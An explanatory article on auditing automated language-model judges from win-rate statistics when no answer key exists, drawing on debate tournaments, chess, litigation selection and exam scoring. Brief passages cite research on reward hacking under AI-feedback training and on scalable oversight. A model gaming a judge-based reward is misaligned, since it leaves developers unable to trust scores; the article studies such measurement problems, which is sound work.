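# Auditing automated judges from outcome statistics when the right answers are unknown

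## Judges whose verdicts cannot be checked

An automated judge is a language model that gives verdicts, such as which of two answers is better, who won a debate, or what grade an essay deserves. Researchers and companies adopted these judges because they are cheap, flexible and easy to scale (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, *LLJ Cards*, 2026), and their use has spread from computer science to the social sciences. Many are used where nobody has a list of correct verdicts to check theirs against. Auditing such a judge means studying patterns in its verdicts, including who wins, how often, and in what circumstances.

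Suppose a research group has a model judge 1,000 debates on contested policy questions, such as whether to lower the voting age or bring back rent control. In each debate, the affirmative side argues for the motion and the negative side argues against it. The negative wins 560 times and the affirmative 440. The group wants to know whether something is wrong with its judge, but nobody has an answer key.

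The *judge* is the person or model that gives the verdict, and a *side* is the position a contestant argues. The group has a *verdict log*, a file with one row per debate that records the motion, who argued which side, who spoke first, how long the speeches were, and who won. The log has no column for *ground truth*, which is the correct verdict, known independently of the judge. The group couldn't fill that column by asking the same model a second time, because the 1,000 new verdicts would come from the same judge.

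The group could easily audit the judge with that column by counting its mistakes and checking whether they favor one side. Without it, the negative's extra wins have several possible explanations.

The negative side may win more often because the judge favours it and gives it debates it deserved to lose. This is *judge bias*, a systematic tendency to favour some feature, here a side, beyond what that feature contributes to merit. Or the negative may really have deserved to win more often. The motions may be worded so sweepingly that they are hard to defend, or the format may help the negative by giving it the last word. The negative then has a *side advantage*, a real edge that the motion or the format gives one side and that a faultless judge would also reward.

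In chess, one side has an advantage even though no judge decides who played better. White moves first, and the game ends by checkmate, resignation or some other rule. In a database of some 1.9 million recorded games, White won 37.6 percent and Black 28.3 percent, and nearly all the rest were draws. White therefore won 57 percent of the decisive games, about the share that the negative won in the invented debates. Among the strongest chess programs, draws become very common, but White wins an ever larger share of the decisive games, so the advantage does not come from weak play.

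In a debate, the judge's verdict is the only record of who won. The count of 560 therefore reflects both side advantage and judge bias, and we cannot separate the two from the count alone.

Alternatively, the better debaters may have happened to argue the negative more often. A fair judge would then produce the same lopsided verdicts even if arguing the negative gave no advantage.

Finally, the judge's verdicts may contain *random error*, which is variation that favours no feature and differs from one run, or one judge, to the next. Language models are prone to it because they normally choose their words partly by chance, and a setting called temperature controls how much. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) summarises earlier tests in which model judges repeated their own verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature zero, and as little as 70 percent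 of the time at temperature one.

Random error alone is a poor explanation of the negative's 560 wins, though. A judge that tossed a fair coin for every debate would give the negative 560 or more wins in only about one log in 12,000. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, its errors move a lopsided count closer to 500.

Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts reduces random error but not bias. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) asked their judge about every case eight times and used the average, so six votes out of eight for one contestant counted as 0.75. A judge that leans towards the negative does so in all eight runs, so the bias remains in the average.

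### Why there is no answer key

In the invented case, there is no answer key because the questions are partly about values. Research might establish how rent control affects the supply of housing, but the winner of the debate may depend on how much a sitting tenant's security should count against a newcomer's chance of finding a flat, which research will not settle.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran a real experiment of this sort. They selected 145 questions from a pool of moral dilemmas and contested opinion questions, one of which asked whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four language models debated every question against one another, and a less capable model judged. In one of the two formats, each pair of models debated a question twice, swapping positions the second time, and the judge read every debate in two arrangements.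 This produced 24 verdicts per question, or 3,480 in total, none of which could be marked right or wrong. Carro and colleagues state that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they used win rates instead.

Elsewhere, something close to a right answer exists but costs too much to obtain. In Texas, an automated engine gives the first score to pupils' written answers in the state exams, and at least a quarter of the answers also go to human scorers, according to the Texas Education Agency. The engine is an automated judge because it grades the answers by program, though state officials stress that it differs from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year, the agency told Menchaca (2026) for *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*.

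Texas schools can ask for a human to rescore an answer. They did so 64,489 times for the spring 2026 reading exams, up from 21,620 the year before, and the state raised more than 13,300 reading scores as a result. Schools choose which scores to contest, presumably the ones that look too low, so the corrections are no guide to how often the scoring engine errs overall, though they may be the nearest thing to ground truth for those pupils. For 42 percent of the raised scores, the original scorer was also human, which makes it hard to treat any one human reading as the correct score.

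People who check the output of language models also choose what to check. *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes reviewers who spend a limited budget on fluent or high-impact outputs and often leave weak and ambiguous ones unread. An auditor who has only these reviewers' labels cannot extend them to the unread outputs without assuming something about how those outputs differ from the reviewed ones.

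The hardest case is a task too difficult for the people who would have to write the answer key. Researchers call the general problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors *scalable oversight*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty in training, where human supervision may be scarce or limited as well as less capable than the system being trained.

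Debate is one proposed remedy. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a human or a weaker model decides between them, in the hope that each debater will expose the other's errors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate with both human and model judges, on scientific and technological topics that few members of the public know well. They wrote the true and false statements themselves, so they had an answer key that supervisors using debate in practice would lack.

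Developers can also use such judges' verdicts to train the next model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model produces answers, an automated judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind observe that a developer with correct labels would simply train on those. Their examples of tasks that lack such labels, and so need a judge, are summarising long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values.

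To simulate a missing answer key, the researchers trained a model on mathematics problems with known answers, but kept the answers out of the judge-based training and used them only to measure the results. The judge was a smaller model that could itself solve about two thirds of the problems, and the model in training soon passed that level. Outside an experiment, a developer would see the judge's scores but not the trained model's accuracy, and so would not know when to stop training.

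Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, give an example of how a verdict becomes a reward. Their models answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earns 1, a rejected answer earns 0, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. If the grader accepts an answer with probability *p*, answering earns *p* on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns only when *p* is above one half. When the grader is a language model, *p* may differ from the probability that the answer is true.

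Developers most commonly use judges to compare the outputs of two models, or two versions of one model, and find out which gives better answers. Norman and colleagues call this the dominant way of evaluating language models and point to hundreds of documented commercial deployments. Zhang and colleagues describe judges as a routine part of choosing between models. Many of the outputs are not simply correct or incorrect. One answer may be more complete and the other clearer, and how much each quality matters depends on the task.

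### What an auditor may have to work with

What the research group can learn about its judge depends on what it holds besides the number 560.

At a minimum it has the log of past verdicts. From this it can compute the *side win rate*, the share of contests that one side won, which is 56 percent for the negative. It can also compute how often the last speaker, the longer speech, or a side with any other recorded feature won. But nobody controlled how these features were assigned. If debaters chose their own sides, the experienced ones may have preferred the negative, and nobody could tell that from the win rate.

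A log of debates is more informative if the organisers assigned sides at random, for example by coin toss. Strong debaters then argue the negative about half the time, so across 1,000 debates the two sides are unlikely to differ much in skill. This largely rules out skill as the explanation if one side wins much more often, but it doesn't separate judge bias from a real advantage in arguing that side.

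Some experiments get the same benefit by design. In 2025, Carro and colleagues had each pair of models argue both positions, so each debater's skill counted equally for both. In their 2026 experiments, the two debaters were copies of one model, so neither side had a more skilled debater.

The group could also assign debates at random between two judges, so that each received a similar mix of motions and debaters. If one judge then ruled for the negative in 65 percent of its debates and the other in 50 percent, a difference in the cases would be an unlikely explanation. The group would know that the judges differ, but not which of them, if either, was right.

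From both kinds of log, an auditor can compute *outcome statistics* in the strict sense, which are figures based on verdicts the judge has already given. Permission to run the judge again on altered inputs allows the auditor to gather a different kind of evidence, by experiment. The group can take debate number 417, change one thing, and submit it again. If the change cannot affect who deserved to win, such as reversing the order of the two speeches on the page, then a consistent shift in the verdicts counts against the judge, even without an answer key. The group can also resubmit the unchanged debate several times to see how much of the judge's behaviour is random error.

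Getting repeated verdicts from human judges on altered copies of a debate is slow and awkward, because they remember the first reading and it affects their second verdict. In the 2026 study, Carro and colleagues let each participant judge only one debate, so that no debate could influence the verdict on another. They collected 507 decisions from humans and more than 75,000 from model judges. A model that starts a fresh session has no memory of the last one, so it can judge the same debate a hundred times without earlier readings affecting its verdict.

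Judging the debates again is also cheap. The 21 judge models that Norman and colleagues compared cost between $0.15 and $5 per million input tokens in April 2026. A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. In the 2025 debates, each of the two debaters had three turns of about 200 words, so a debate comes to about 1,200 words, or roughly 2,000 tokens with the judge's instructions. Judging all 1,000 debates again would therefore take about two million input tokens and cost between $0.30 and $10. This estimate leaves out the judge's output, which adds a negligible amount for a one-word verdict but could multiply the cost if the judge writes out long reasoning first. Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 verdicts in five weeks.

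Permission may be harder to get. To rerun the judge, the auditor needs the same model, the same instructions and the full text of the debates, and an outsider may have none of these. Norman and colleagues warn that companies update the models they host, sometimes without announcing it, so a rerun six months later may test a different judge from the one that produced the log.

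## What a win rate can and cannot show

The affirmative's win rate depends on how often the affirmative deserves to win and on how the judge votes when it does and when it doesn't. Let *p* be the share of debates that the affirmative deserves to win. Let *a* be the chance that the judge votes affirmative in those debates, and *b* the chance that the judge votes affirmative in debates that the negative deserves to win. A perfect judge has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.

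In 1,000 debates the affirmative deserves to win 1,000*p*, and the judge awards it a fraction *a* of them. It deserves to lose the other 1,000(1 − *p*), and the judge mistakenly awards it a fraction *b* of those. The affirmative's win rate, *w*, is therefore

*w* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) gives this formula for judges that mark single answers right or wrong, and notes that it also holds for judges that pick the better of two. A verdict log gives *w*, but the other three quantities are unknown, and one equation is not enough to determine them.

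Suppose the affirmative won 600 debates out of 1,000. Three very different judges could have produced that count.

| Judge | *p* | *a* | *b* | Deserved affirmative wins | Undeserved affirmative wins | Wrong verdicts in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Biased towards the affirmative | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 450 | 150 | 200 |
| Ignores merit | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 300 | 300 | 500 |

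For the judge that ignores merit, any other value of *p* would have given the same result, because *p* drops out of the formula when *a* and *b* are equal.

Even a million debates, which would let the group estimate *w* to within about a tenth of a percentage point, would not rule out any of the three judges. Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it exactly. Here *w* is identified, but *p*, *a* and *b* are not.

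An even split is just as ambiguous. If the affirmative deserves to win 500 of 1,000 debates, a perfect judge gives it 500 wins, but so does a judge that is always wrong (*a* = 0, *b* = 1), and a judge that tosses a coin gives it 500 on average. Fischman's *Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* describes two human judges who each find for plaintiffs half the time. They might agree on every case or on none, and even if they always agreed, they could be always right or always wrong. Norris (2017), in *Judicial Errors*, found the same problem in Canadian refugee appeals. Approval rates alone could not distinguish a judge who approved exactly the claimants who met the legal standard from one who approved the same share at random.

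Two biases can also cancel each other out. In a pilot experiment for *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024), GPT-3.5 wrote an analysis before naming a winner, a technique that earlier work had recommended for reducing position bias. The researchers concluded that writing the analysis had probably added a bias towards the pro side. The con side always came second, so this new bias worked against the model's existing preference for the second position, and the verdicts could look more balanced even though both biases remained.

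### When the mistakes cancel

Subtracting *p* from both sides of the formula gives

*w* − *p* = (1 − *p*)*b* − *p*(1 − *a*)

The error in the measured win rate equals the share of debates that the affirmative wrongly wins minus the share that it wrongly loses. The win rate is therefore correct whenever the judge makes equally many mistakes in each direction, even if the judge is often wrong.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) works through a judge with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.3, the same values as the biased judge in the table. Its raw rate equals the share of deserved wins when *p* is 0.75, but is too high when *p* is lower and too low when *p* is higher. At *p* = 0.9, for example, the affirmative would win only 84 percent of cases. The direction of the error therefore depends on the mix of cases, even when *a* and *b* stay the same.

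Real judges show the same pattern. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a confidence interval around a judge's raw win rate contained the win rate from human labels. When GPT-5.2 judged comparisons involving Gemini 2.5 Pro, the interval nearly always contained the human-label rate, because the judge's errors happened to offset each other. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same model, the interval never contained it.

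An auditor who knew *a* and *b* could solve the formula for *p*, giving *p* = (*w* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. But estimating *a* and *b* requires cases with known answers, and using estimates from a different set of cases is risky. On biology questions, Fiedler found that *a* − *b* for the judge Mistral Large was about 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. Using one estimate for both models could even reverse their ranking.

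An auditor without labels can still draw some conclusions by assuming that *a* and *b* stay fixed and that *a* is larger than *b*, meaning that the judge responds to merit at least somewhat. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) shows that under assumptions of this kind, a judge that marks answers only correct or incorrect can rank models correctly, though their true scores remain unknown. With three or more grades, even the ranking can be wrong. Under the same assumptions, if the affirmative side in a set of debates wins 60 percent on housing motions and 45 percent on voting motions, it deserved to win more often on housing. How much more often is unknown, and a judge with a special dislike of rent control would break the assumption that *a* and *b* stay fixed.

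### From a lopsided count to a biased judge

People who find a lopsided win rate often reason to a biased judge as follows:

1. The organisers assigned sides at random.
2. Neither side has the better case on average.
3. One side wins more often than chance would explain.
4. So the judge is biased.

In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models judged 60 debates between different language models, and the opposition won 43 of them (71.7 percent). The paper lists this as an unexplained bias towards the opposition "despite balanced topic construction", but it draws its main conclusions from other evidence. The jury was unanimous in only 38.3 percent of its decisions. If each debate were a fair coin toss, the opposition would win at least 43 of 60 less than once in a thousand tries, so luck is a poor explanation, and the cause is more likely to be the judge, the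 topics or both.

Assigning sides by coin toss before each debate evens out the contestants' skill, but it doesn't change the motion, the burden of proving it or the order of the speeches.

Suppose, for example, that two copies of one model debate whether to lower the voting age to three, taking turns on each side. The copies are equally skilled, so each should win about half its debates, but a sensible judge will still give nearly all the debates to the negative side.

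The argument therefore depends on the claim that neither side has the better case on average (*p* = 0.5). Nothing in the log supports this claim. The organisers may have picked motions that looked balanced to them, but nobody has checked that judgement. Organisers of human tournaments test their motions against past win rates, but those rates also come from judges' decisions.

A better approach is to reword the motions. The group could run every motion in both directions, such as "lower the voting age" and "keep the voting age where it is". If who deserves to win depends only on which policy is better, *p* is 0.5, because the better policy's defenders are affirmative under one wording and negative under the other. The group does not need to know which policy is better. But a side's role can also affect whether it deserves to win, and rewording does not remove that effect. If the rules put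 the burden of proof on the affirmative, a debate that proves nothing goes to the negative under both wordings, and *p* is below 0.5 even with a faultless judge.

The usual calculation of whether one side wins more often than chance would explain treats every debate as independent, which can mislead when many debates share a motion. Suppose the 1,000 debates used only ten motions, with 100 debates on each. If nine motions split evenly and the tenth was so badly worded that the negative won every time, the negative would win 550 debates. The imbalance would be real for those ten motions but a poor guide to results on the next ten.

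If all the premises hold and *p* is exactly 0.5, a win rate other than one half means that the judge makes more mistakes in one direction than in the other. The win rate does not determine how many mistakes there are in total. In the research group's log, the negative won 560 debates. If it should have won 500, at least 60 verdicts were wrong. As many as 940 could have been wrong, if the judge gave the negative all 500 debates it should have lost and only 60 of those it should have won.

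A high win rate for the negative also would not show that the judge favors that side as such. If the negative always speaks last and tends to speak longer, a judge that favors the last speech or longer speeches would produce the same log.

### Irrelevant and possibly relevant features

The missing value of *p* stops being an obstacle when the auditor studies a feature that cannot affect the right verdict. Suppose the group submits two written opening cases for each motion, prepared independently, and runs the judge twice on every pair. In one run the affirmative's case is printed first, and in the other it is printed second. The affirmative wins 55 percent of the time when printed first and 47 percent when printed second. It deserved to win the same debates both times, so *p* is the same in both runs, and the difference between the two rates is

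*w*₁ − *w*₂ = *p*(*a*₁ − *a*₂) + (1 − *p*)(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

where the small numbers mark the run. If printing order left the judge's behaviour alone, *a* and *b* would not change and the difference would be zero for every possible value of *p*. It is eight points. Provided the gap is too large for random error, the judge is responding to printing order.

Printing order is an *irrelevant feature*, one that cannot affect the right verdict. Suppose now that the affirmative wins 60 percent of the debates in which it spoke longer and 45 percent of the rest. A perfect judge would produce those figures if the affirmative deserved to win 60 percent of the first group and 45 percent of the second, which it might if good debaters find more to say. Length is a *possibly relevant feature*, one that may affect the right verdict or may only correlate with merit. The difference in win rates then mixes a change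 in *p* with changes in *a* and *b*, and the auditor again has too many unknowns to separate them.

A feature that has no bearing on merit can still be correlated with it in the log, so a difference in win rates doesn't by itself show bias. If a company's software always prints the newer model's answer first, and newer models are usually better, first answers will win more often even with a perfect judge. The auditor needs either random assignment of the feature or permission to rerun the judge with the feature changed.

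How clearly a feature is irrelevant to the verdict depends on the example. The *slot*, the position where the judge sees an answer, is clearly irrelevant when two models have answered the same question separately. But in a debate transcript where the second speech replies to the first, putting the reply first garbles the text, and a changed verdict might be a reasonable response to a worse transcript.

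A label such as "B" has almost no bearing on which text should win. An auditor can swap the letters while leaving both texts in place, which separates a preference for a letter from a preference for a position. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* treats these as distinct biases and also identifies an effect of which side speaks last. With the influence of these effects removed, GPT-3.5 still leaned towards the pro side and GPT-4 towards the con side. Side may be a relevant feature, so neither leaning alone would show that a judge is biased. But if two judges read the same debates, *p* is the same for both, so opposite leanings cannot both be right. Later sections discuss how much error such disagreement implies.

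An auditor who changes the speakers' labels also has to change any references to them in the speeches, such as "B's second argument". Labels such as "Pro" and "Con" also carry meaning that single letters do not.

An author's name is a harder case, because whether it may count depends on what the judge was supposed to decide, and no amount of data on its verdicts will settle that. In an essay competition, the name adds nothing to the essay, so a judge is biased if it gives the same text a higher grade when the auditor puts a famous name on it. In a log of ordinary verdicts, though, famous authors may win more because they write better. But if the question is whether to believe a medical claim, a cardiologist's signature is evidence. A judge told to assess only the text would break its instructions by using the names, even if that made it more accurate.

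A high win rate for last speakers may not be a sign of judge bias. The last speaker can answer everything and nobody can answer back, so they may really finish with the better case. Debate rules can reduce this advantage. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* instructed the judge to discount replies to early arguments that a debater saved for the final speech, and to treat unanswered arguments as conceded. Some last-minute rebuttals deserve less credit under those rules, so an auditor has to know the rules before deciding how much of a last speaker's success is excessive.

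Length causes the most trouble in practice. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes early experiments in which win rates rose above the baseline after the researchers changed the debaters' prompts and procedures. They could not tell whether the arguments had become stronger or the judge preferred longer ones. Length is hard to separate from quality because extra words can add evidence. Padding an answer with sentences that add nothing comes closer to a clean test, although a reader who wanted a short answer could still reasonably object to the padding.

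### Which cases reach the judge

A win rate covers only the cases in the log, and it depends on how those cases were chosen as well as on the judge. A change in the selection can shift the win rate by itself or hide a change in the judge. Legal scholars have debated this problem for forty years because many lawsuits settle before a judge rules on them.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that settlement pushes the share of trials won by plaintiffs, the people who sue, towards 50 percent whatever the legal standard. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), explain the model behind the claim. In the model, every dispute is a point on a line, placed by how careless the defendant was, and the legal standard is a mark on that line. The court makes no mistakes, so it finds for the plaintiff in every case at or beyond the mark and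 for the defendant in every case short of it. Each party knows only roughly where its case lies, and so can only estimate the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if the plaintiff's estimate exceeds the defendant's by enough to outweigh the extra cost of a trial.

Suppose the damages are $100,000 and a trial would cost the parties $20,000 more in total than settling. They will go to trial only if their estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning differ by more than 20 percentage points. If the plaintiff places the case exactly at the mark needed to win, and the defendant places it one standard deviation of their errors below that mark, they estimate the chance at 50 percent and 16 percent, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead places the case two standard deviations below the mark and the defendant three, their estimates are about 2 percent and 0.1 percent, so they settle.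 The parties disagree about the facts by the same amount in both cases, but only the case close to the mark goes to trial.

Tried cases therefore cluster around the mark, with roughly half on each side. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches exactly 50 percent, provided both parties have the same amount at stake. If the law moves in favour of plaintiffs, the parties settle a different set of disputes and the rate returns to 50 percent. Priest and Klein inferred that trial win rates carry no information about the legal standard. The same reasoning applies to a judge with a known leaning, since in this model a leaning only moves the mark. In the formula, settlement changes *p* among the cases the judge sees.

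Klerman and Lee (2014) replied in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that the 50 percent result holds exactly only in the limit as the parties' errors approach zero, and in that limit no cases go to trial. When cases do go to trial, the parties are making errors, and selection reduces changes in the win rate without eliminating them. Under a range of assumptions about the mix of disputes and how parties bargain, a large enough shift in the law towards plaintiffs raises the share of trials they win.

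How close real courts are to the limit depends partly on how many disputes settle. Priest and Klein saw that about 1 percent of American disputes went to trial and assumed the other 99 percent settled. In their 2025 review, Klerman and Lee point out that judges end many cases by ruling on motions before trial, and they put the American settlement rate at around two thirds. They know of only one direct test of the claim that win rates carry no information. In that test, Siegelman and Donohue expected employment discrimination suits to be weaker in recessions, when people who lose a job have more reason to sue, and found that plaintiffs did win less often.

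Gelbach, in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate* (2013, revised 2016), thinks Klerman and Lee are too optimistic because their conditions are hard to check. One condition concerns the shape of the distribution of case quality, an abstraction that nobody can measure. The condition holds for the normal distribution but fails for another standard distribution that looks almost identical on a graph.

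Gelbach also shows how a legal change that favours plaintiffs can lower their win rate. In an example with invented numbers, plaintiffs have a 20, 50 or 80 percent chance of winning, and the three kinds of case are equally common. Defendants know which kind of case they are in. Plaintiffs don't, and they demand a sum that only defendants in the 80 percent cases will pay. The other cases go to trial, where plaintiffs win 35 percent of the time. Then the law changes, and most of the 20 percent cases become 50 percent cases. Plaintiffs now do better by demanding a smaller sum that defendants in the 50 percent cases will also pay. Only the cases that still have a 20 percent chance go to trial, so the plaintiffs' win rate falls to 20 percent.

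Klerman and Lee's case is strongest for changes and comparisons, and much weaker for judging whether a single rate is too high. Lahav and Siegelman (2019), in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, found that plaintiffs' win rate in American federal civil cases fell from almost 70 percent in 1985 to about 30 percent in 1995. Changes in the mix of cases could account for about 60 percent of the fall, but the obvious explanations left about 14 percentage points unexplained. Lahav and Siegelman thought the courts owed the public an explanation, but declined to call either 70 or 30 percent the proper rate.

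The research group chose the motions for its 1,000 debates, and that choice can affect the win rate even though no debates are settled out of court. Suppose the group had tried out a larger set of motions on the same judge and kept only those on which the verdicts split evenly, hoping for a balanced test. If the judge leans towards the negative, the affirmative will have the better case on most of the remaining motions, by just enough to offset the judge's leaning. Each side would then win close to 50 percent of the debates despite the judge's bias, because that bias had helped to select the motions.

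## Side win rates in human debate tournaments

Like the research group, organisers of debate tournaments collect thousands of verdicts without an answer key and want to know whether one side had an advantage. Their methods need little more than a count of wins, so anyone with an automated judge's log can use them.

### How a tournament produces its data

Debaters at most tournaments don't choose their sides. *Seven Modest Proposals for Debate Tabulation* (Hanes, 2018) describes the traditional method, in which organisers draw sides at random in odd-numbered rounds and every team switches in the next round. After six rounds each team has argued each side three times, so strong teams don't argue the negative more often than weak ones.

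*The Swiss Tournament Model* (Hua, 2017) studied American high school policy debate, where organisers pair teams at random for the first two rounds and then match teams whose numbers of wins are equal or differ by one, a practice called power-matching. Policy debaters argue one resolution all year, and Hua's data for the 2009–10 season cover 13,310 debates. Many other tournaments set a new motion for each round and have every room argue it at once, so 30 teams produce only 15 verdicts on each motion.

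Power-matching changes the side win rate even if the motion and the judges stay the same. Hua uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which every team has a strength and a team of strength 9 beats a team of strength 1 in 90 percent of their debates, or 9/(9 + 1). Suppose that arguing the negative multiplies a team's strength by 1.5. The negative then wins 60 percent of debates between equal teams. In the nine-to-one mismatch, the stronger team wins 93 percent of its debates as negative and 86 percent as affirmative. If it argues each side equally often, the negative's overall win rate is just under 54 percent. A motion will therefore look more lopsided in the last round, when the teams in each room are well matched, than in the first.

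Power-matching shrinks win-rate gaps tied to a trait that debaters carry from round to round, such as gender. Tartakovsky's *New Evidence on Gender Disparities in Competitive High School Lincoln-Douglas Debate* (Victory Briefs) examined 89 American tournaments from 2011 to 2016. Women's win rate was 5.7 percentage points below men's in the two randomly paired rounds, and the gap was half that size in later rounds. Debaters who lose early meet weaker opponents later, which narrows the gap whether they lost because they were inexperienced or because a judge was unfair to them.

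### Testing one motion

Tabbycat, a program that tournaments use to pair teams and record results, tests every motion for balance. As Tabbycat's *Standings Rules* explain, the test starts from the assumption that the motion is fair, so that affirmative and negative teams should win equally often. It then measures how far the results depart from an even split. If the affirmative won *A* debates and the negative *N*, out of *n* in all, the chi-squared statistic is

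χ² = (*A* − *n*/2)²/(*n*/2) + (*N* − *n*/2)²/(*n*/2) = (*A* − *N*)²/*n*

One tournament's *Motion Statistics* page lists a motion regretting the European Union's eastern enlargement. The affirmative won 2 debates and the negative 13. An even split would be 7.5 each, so χ² is 11²/15, or about 8.07. The corresponding *p*-value, the chance that a fair motion would give a split at least this lopsided, is about 0.005. Tabbycat labels the motion "imbalanced at 1% level". (Oddly, the page lists the same motion for the round before, when the affirmative won 9 to 6. Somebody may have pasted the wrong text into one of the rounds.)

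At the 2025 Easters tournament, teams debated whether the feminist movement should describe happiness as pleasure rather than as a life lived well. The affirmative won 5 debates and the negative won 9, according to the tournament's *Motion Statistics*. χ² is 4²/14, about 1.14, and the *p*-value is about 0.29. The motion's label is "imbalanced at 50% level", but a *p*-value this high is only weak evidence of imbalance.

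Statisticians normally choose one threshold in advance, most often 5 percent, and call a result significant if its *p*-value falls below it. Tabbycat instead tries a series of thresholds and reports the strictest one that the result passes, a procedure its documentation calls "a little off-book". In a standard *𝜒2 Table*, χ² must exceed 0.455 to pass at the 50 percent level, 2.706 at 10 percent, 3.841 at 5 percent and 6.635 at 1 percent. "Imbalanced at 50% level" therefore means that a fair motion would produce a split at least this uneven between 10 and 50 percent of the time. It does not mean that the motion has a 50 percent chance of being unfair, and it doesn't measure the size of the advantage.

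With 15 rooms, a motion gets the label "probably balanced" only if the sides split 8 to 7. A fair coin tossed 15 times gives an 8 to 7 split 39 percent of the time, so 61 percent of perfectly fair motions would get some kind of "imbalanced" label.

The chi-squared curve is also only an approximation when there are few debates. Exact probabilities are easy to calculate for small counts, and the table gives them for the two results above and three others. The 9–20 result comes from the *Motion Statistics* of the 2025 World Schools championship, the 4–10 from those of the 2022 Australs, and the 17–29 from those of another tournament.

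| Affirmative–negative wins | χ² | Approximate *p* | Exact *p* | Tabbycat's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–13 | 8.07 | 0.005 | 0.007 | imbalanced at 1% level |
| 9–20 | 4.17 | 0.04 | 0.06 | imbalanced at 5% level |
| 17–29 | 3.13 | 0.08 | 0.10 | imbalanced at 10% level |
| 4–10 | 2.57 | 0.11 | 0.18 | imbalanced at 50% level |
| 5–9 | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.42 | imbalanced at 50% level |

The 2 to 13 result is hard to explain by chance, including the chance assignment of teams to sides. The format doesn't look like the main cause either, because the affirmative won 34 debates and the negative 41 in the tournament's other five preliminary rounds. That leaves the motion and the judges. Regret over enlargement may be a hard position to defend, or the judges may have approved of enlargement and given the affirmative less credit than it earned. Tabbycat calls its page "motion balance", but the test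 on it can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Four teams in one room

In British Parliamentary debate, four teams compete in each debate, two on each side, and the judges rank them from first to fourth. The teams are called opening government, opening opposition, closing government and closing opposition, so a team's position combines its side with its place in the speaking order.

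*Cookbook*, a post on a debating blog, gives a test for this format. It defines a motion as fair if teams in all four positions have an equal chance of coming first. Let *N* be the number of rooms and *b*₁ to *b*₄ the shares of rooms in which each position came first. The standard likelihood-ratio statistic for such a test is

*z* = 2*N*[*b*₁ ln(4*b*₁) + *b*₂ ln(4*b*₂) + *b*₃ ln(4*b*₃) + *b*₄ ln(4*b*₄)]

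The statistic *z* is zero when every position's share of first places is one quarter, and it grows as the shares move apart. For a fair motion in a large tournament, *z* follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (because any three shares determine the fourth) and exceeds 7.815 only 5 percent of the time. If the four positions took 16, 6, 10 and 8 first places in 40 rooms, *z* would be about 5.3 and the test would not reject fairness, even though one position won nearly three times as often as another. With 18, 5, 9 and 8 first places, *z* would be about 8.8 and the test would reject fairness.

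The post's author would hesitate to use the test with fewer than twenty rooms. The author also points out that large tournaments will reject more motions than small ones even if the motions are equally fair, because more rooms make a given imbalance easier to detect, so counting "unfair" motions is a poor way to compare organisers.

The test also assumes that a strong team is equally likely to occupy any of the four positions, which the author thinks is roughly true of how tournament software assigns them. The definition of fairness counts only first places, so a position that nearly always came second would look unfair, while one that came first in a quarter of rooms and last in the rest would look fair. The author had considered a more ambitious test, in which every position has an equal chance of every rank.

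### What teams expect before anyone judges

Some tournaments offer three motions in each round and let each team veto the one it likes least. Teams do this before the debate, so the vetoes don't involve any judge's verdict. Tabbycat applies the same chi-squared test to the vetoes, assuming that both sides should veto a fair motion equally often.

The fifth round at Easters had 34 debates, and each team vetoed one motion. Fifteen affirmative teams vetoed the happiness motion, but only two negative teams did. The negative won 9 of the 14 debates on it. That result alone is weak evidence that the motion favoured the negative, but the vetoes also suggest it did, and their imbalance (χ² of 9.9) is much harder to attribute to chance.

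On other motions, the vetoes did not match the results. At the 2025 Parlance tournament, seven government teams and six opposition teams vetoed a motion that India should invest in local sports over global ones, which suggests that debaters thought it was about even. The opposition won all ten debates, according to the tournament's *Motion Statistics*. At Easters, 17 affirmative teams and 4 negative teams vetoed a motion preferring academic schooling to a holistic approach, yet the affirmative won 9 of 12 debates.

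The happiness result may understate the affirmative's difficulties, because the affirmative teams that most wanted to avoid the motion had already struck it. The schooling result could have a similar explanation, if the few affirmative teams that kept the motion were the ones that knew how to argue it. As with lawsuits that settle before trial, the contestants' own forecasts determine which cases the judges see.

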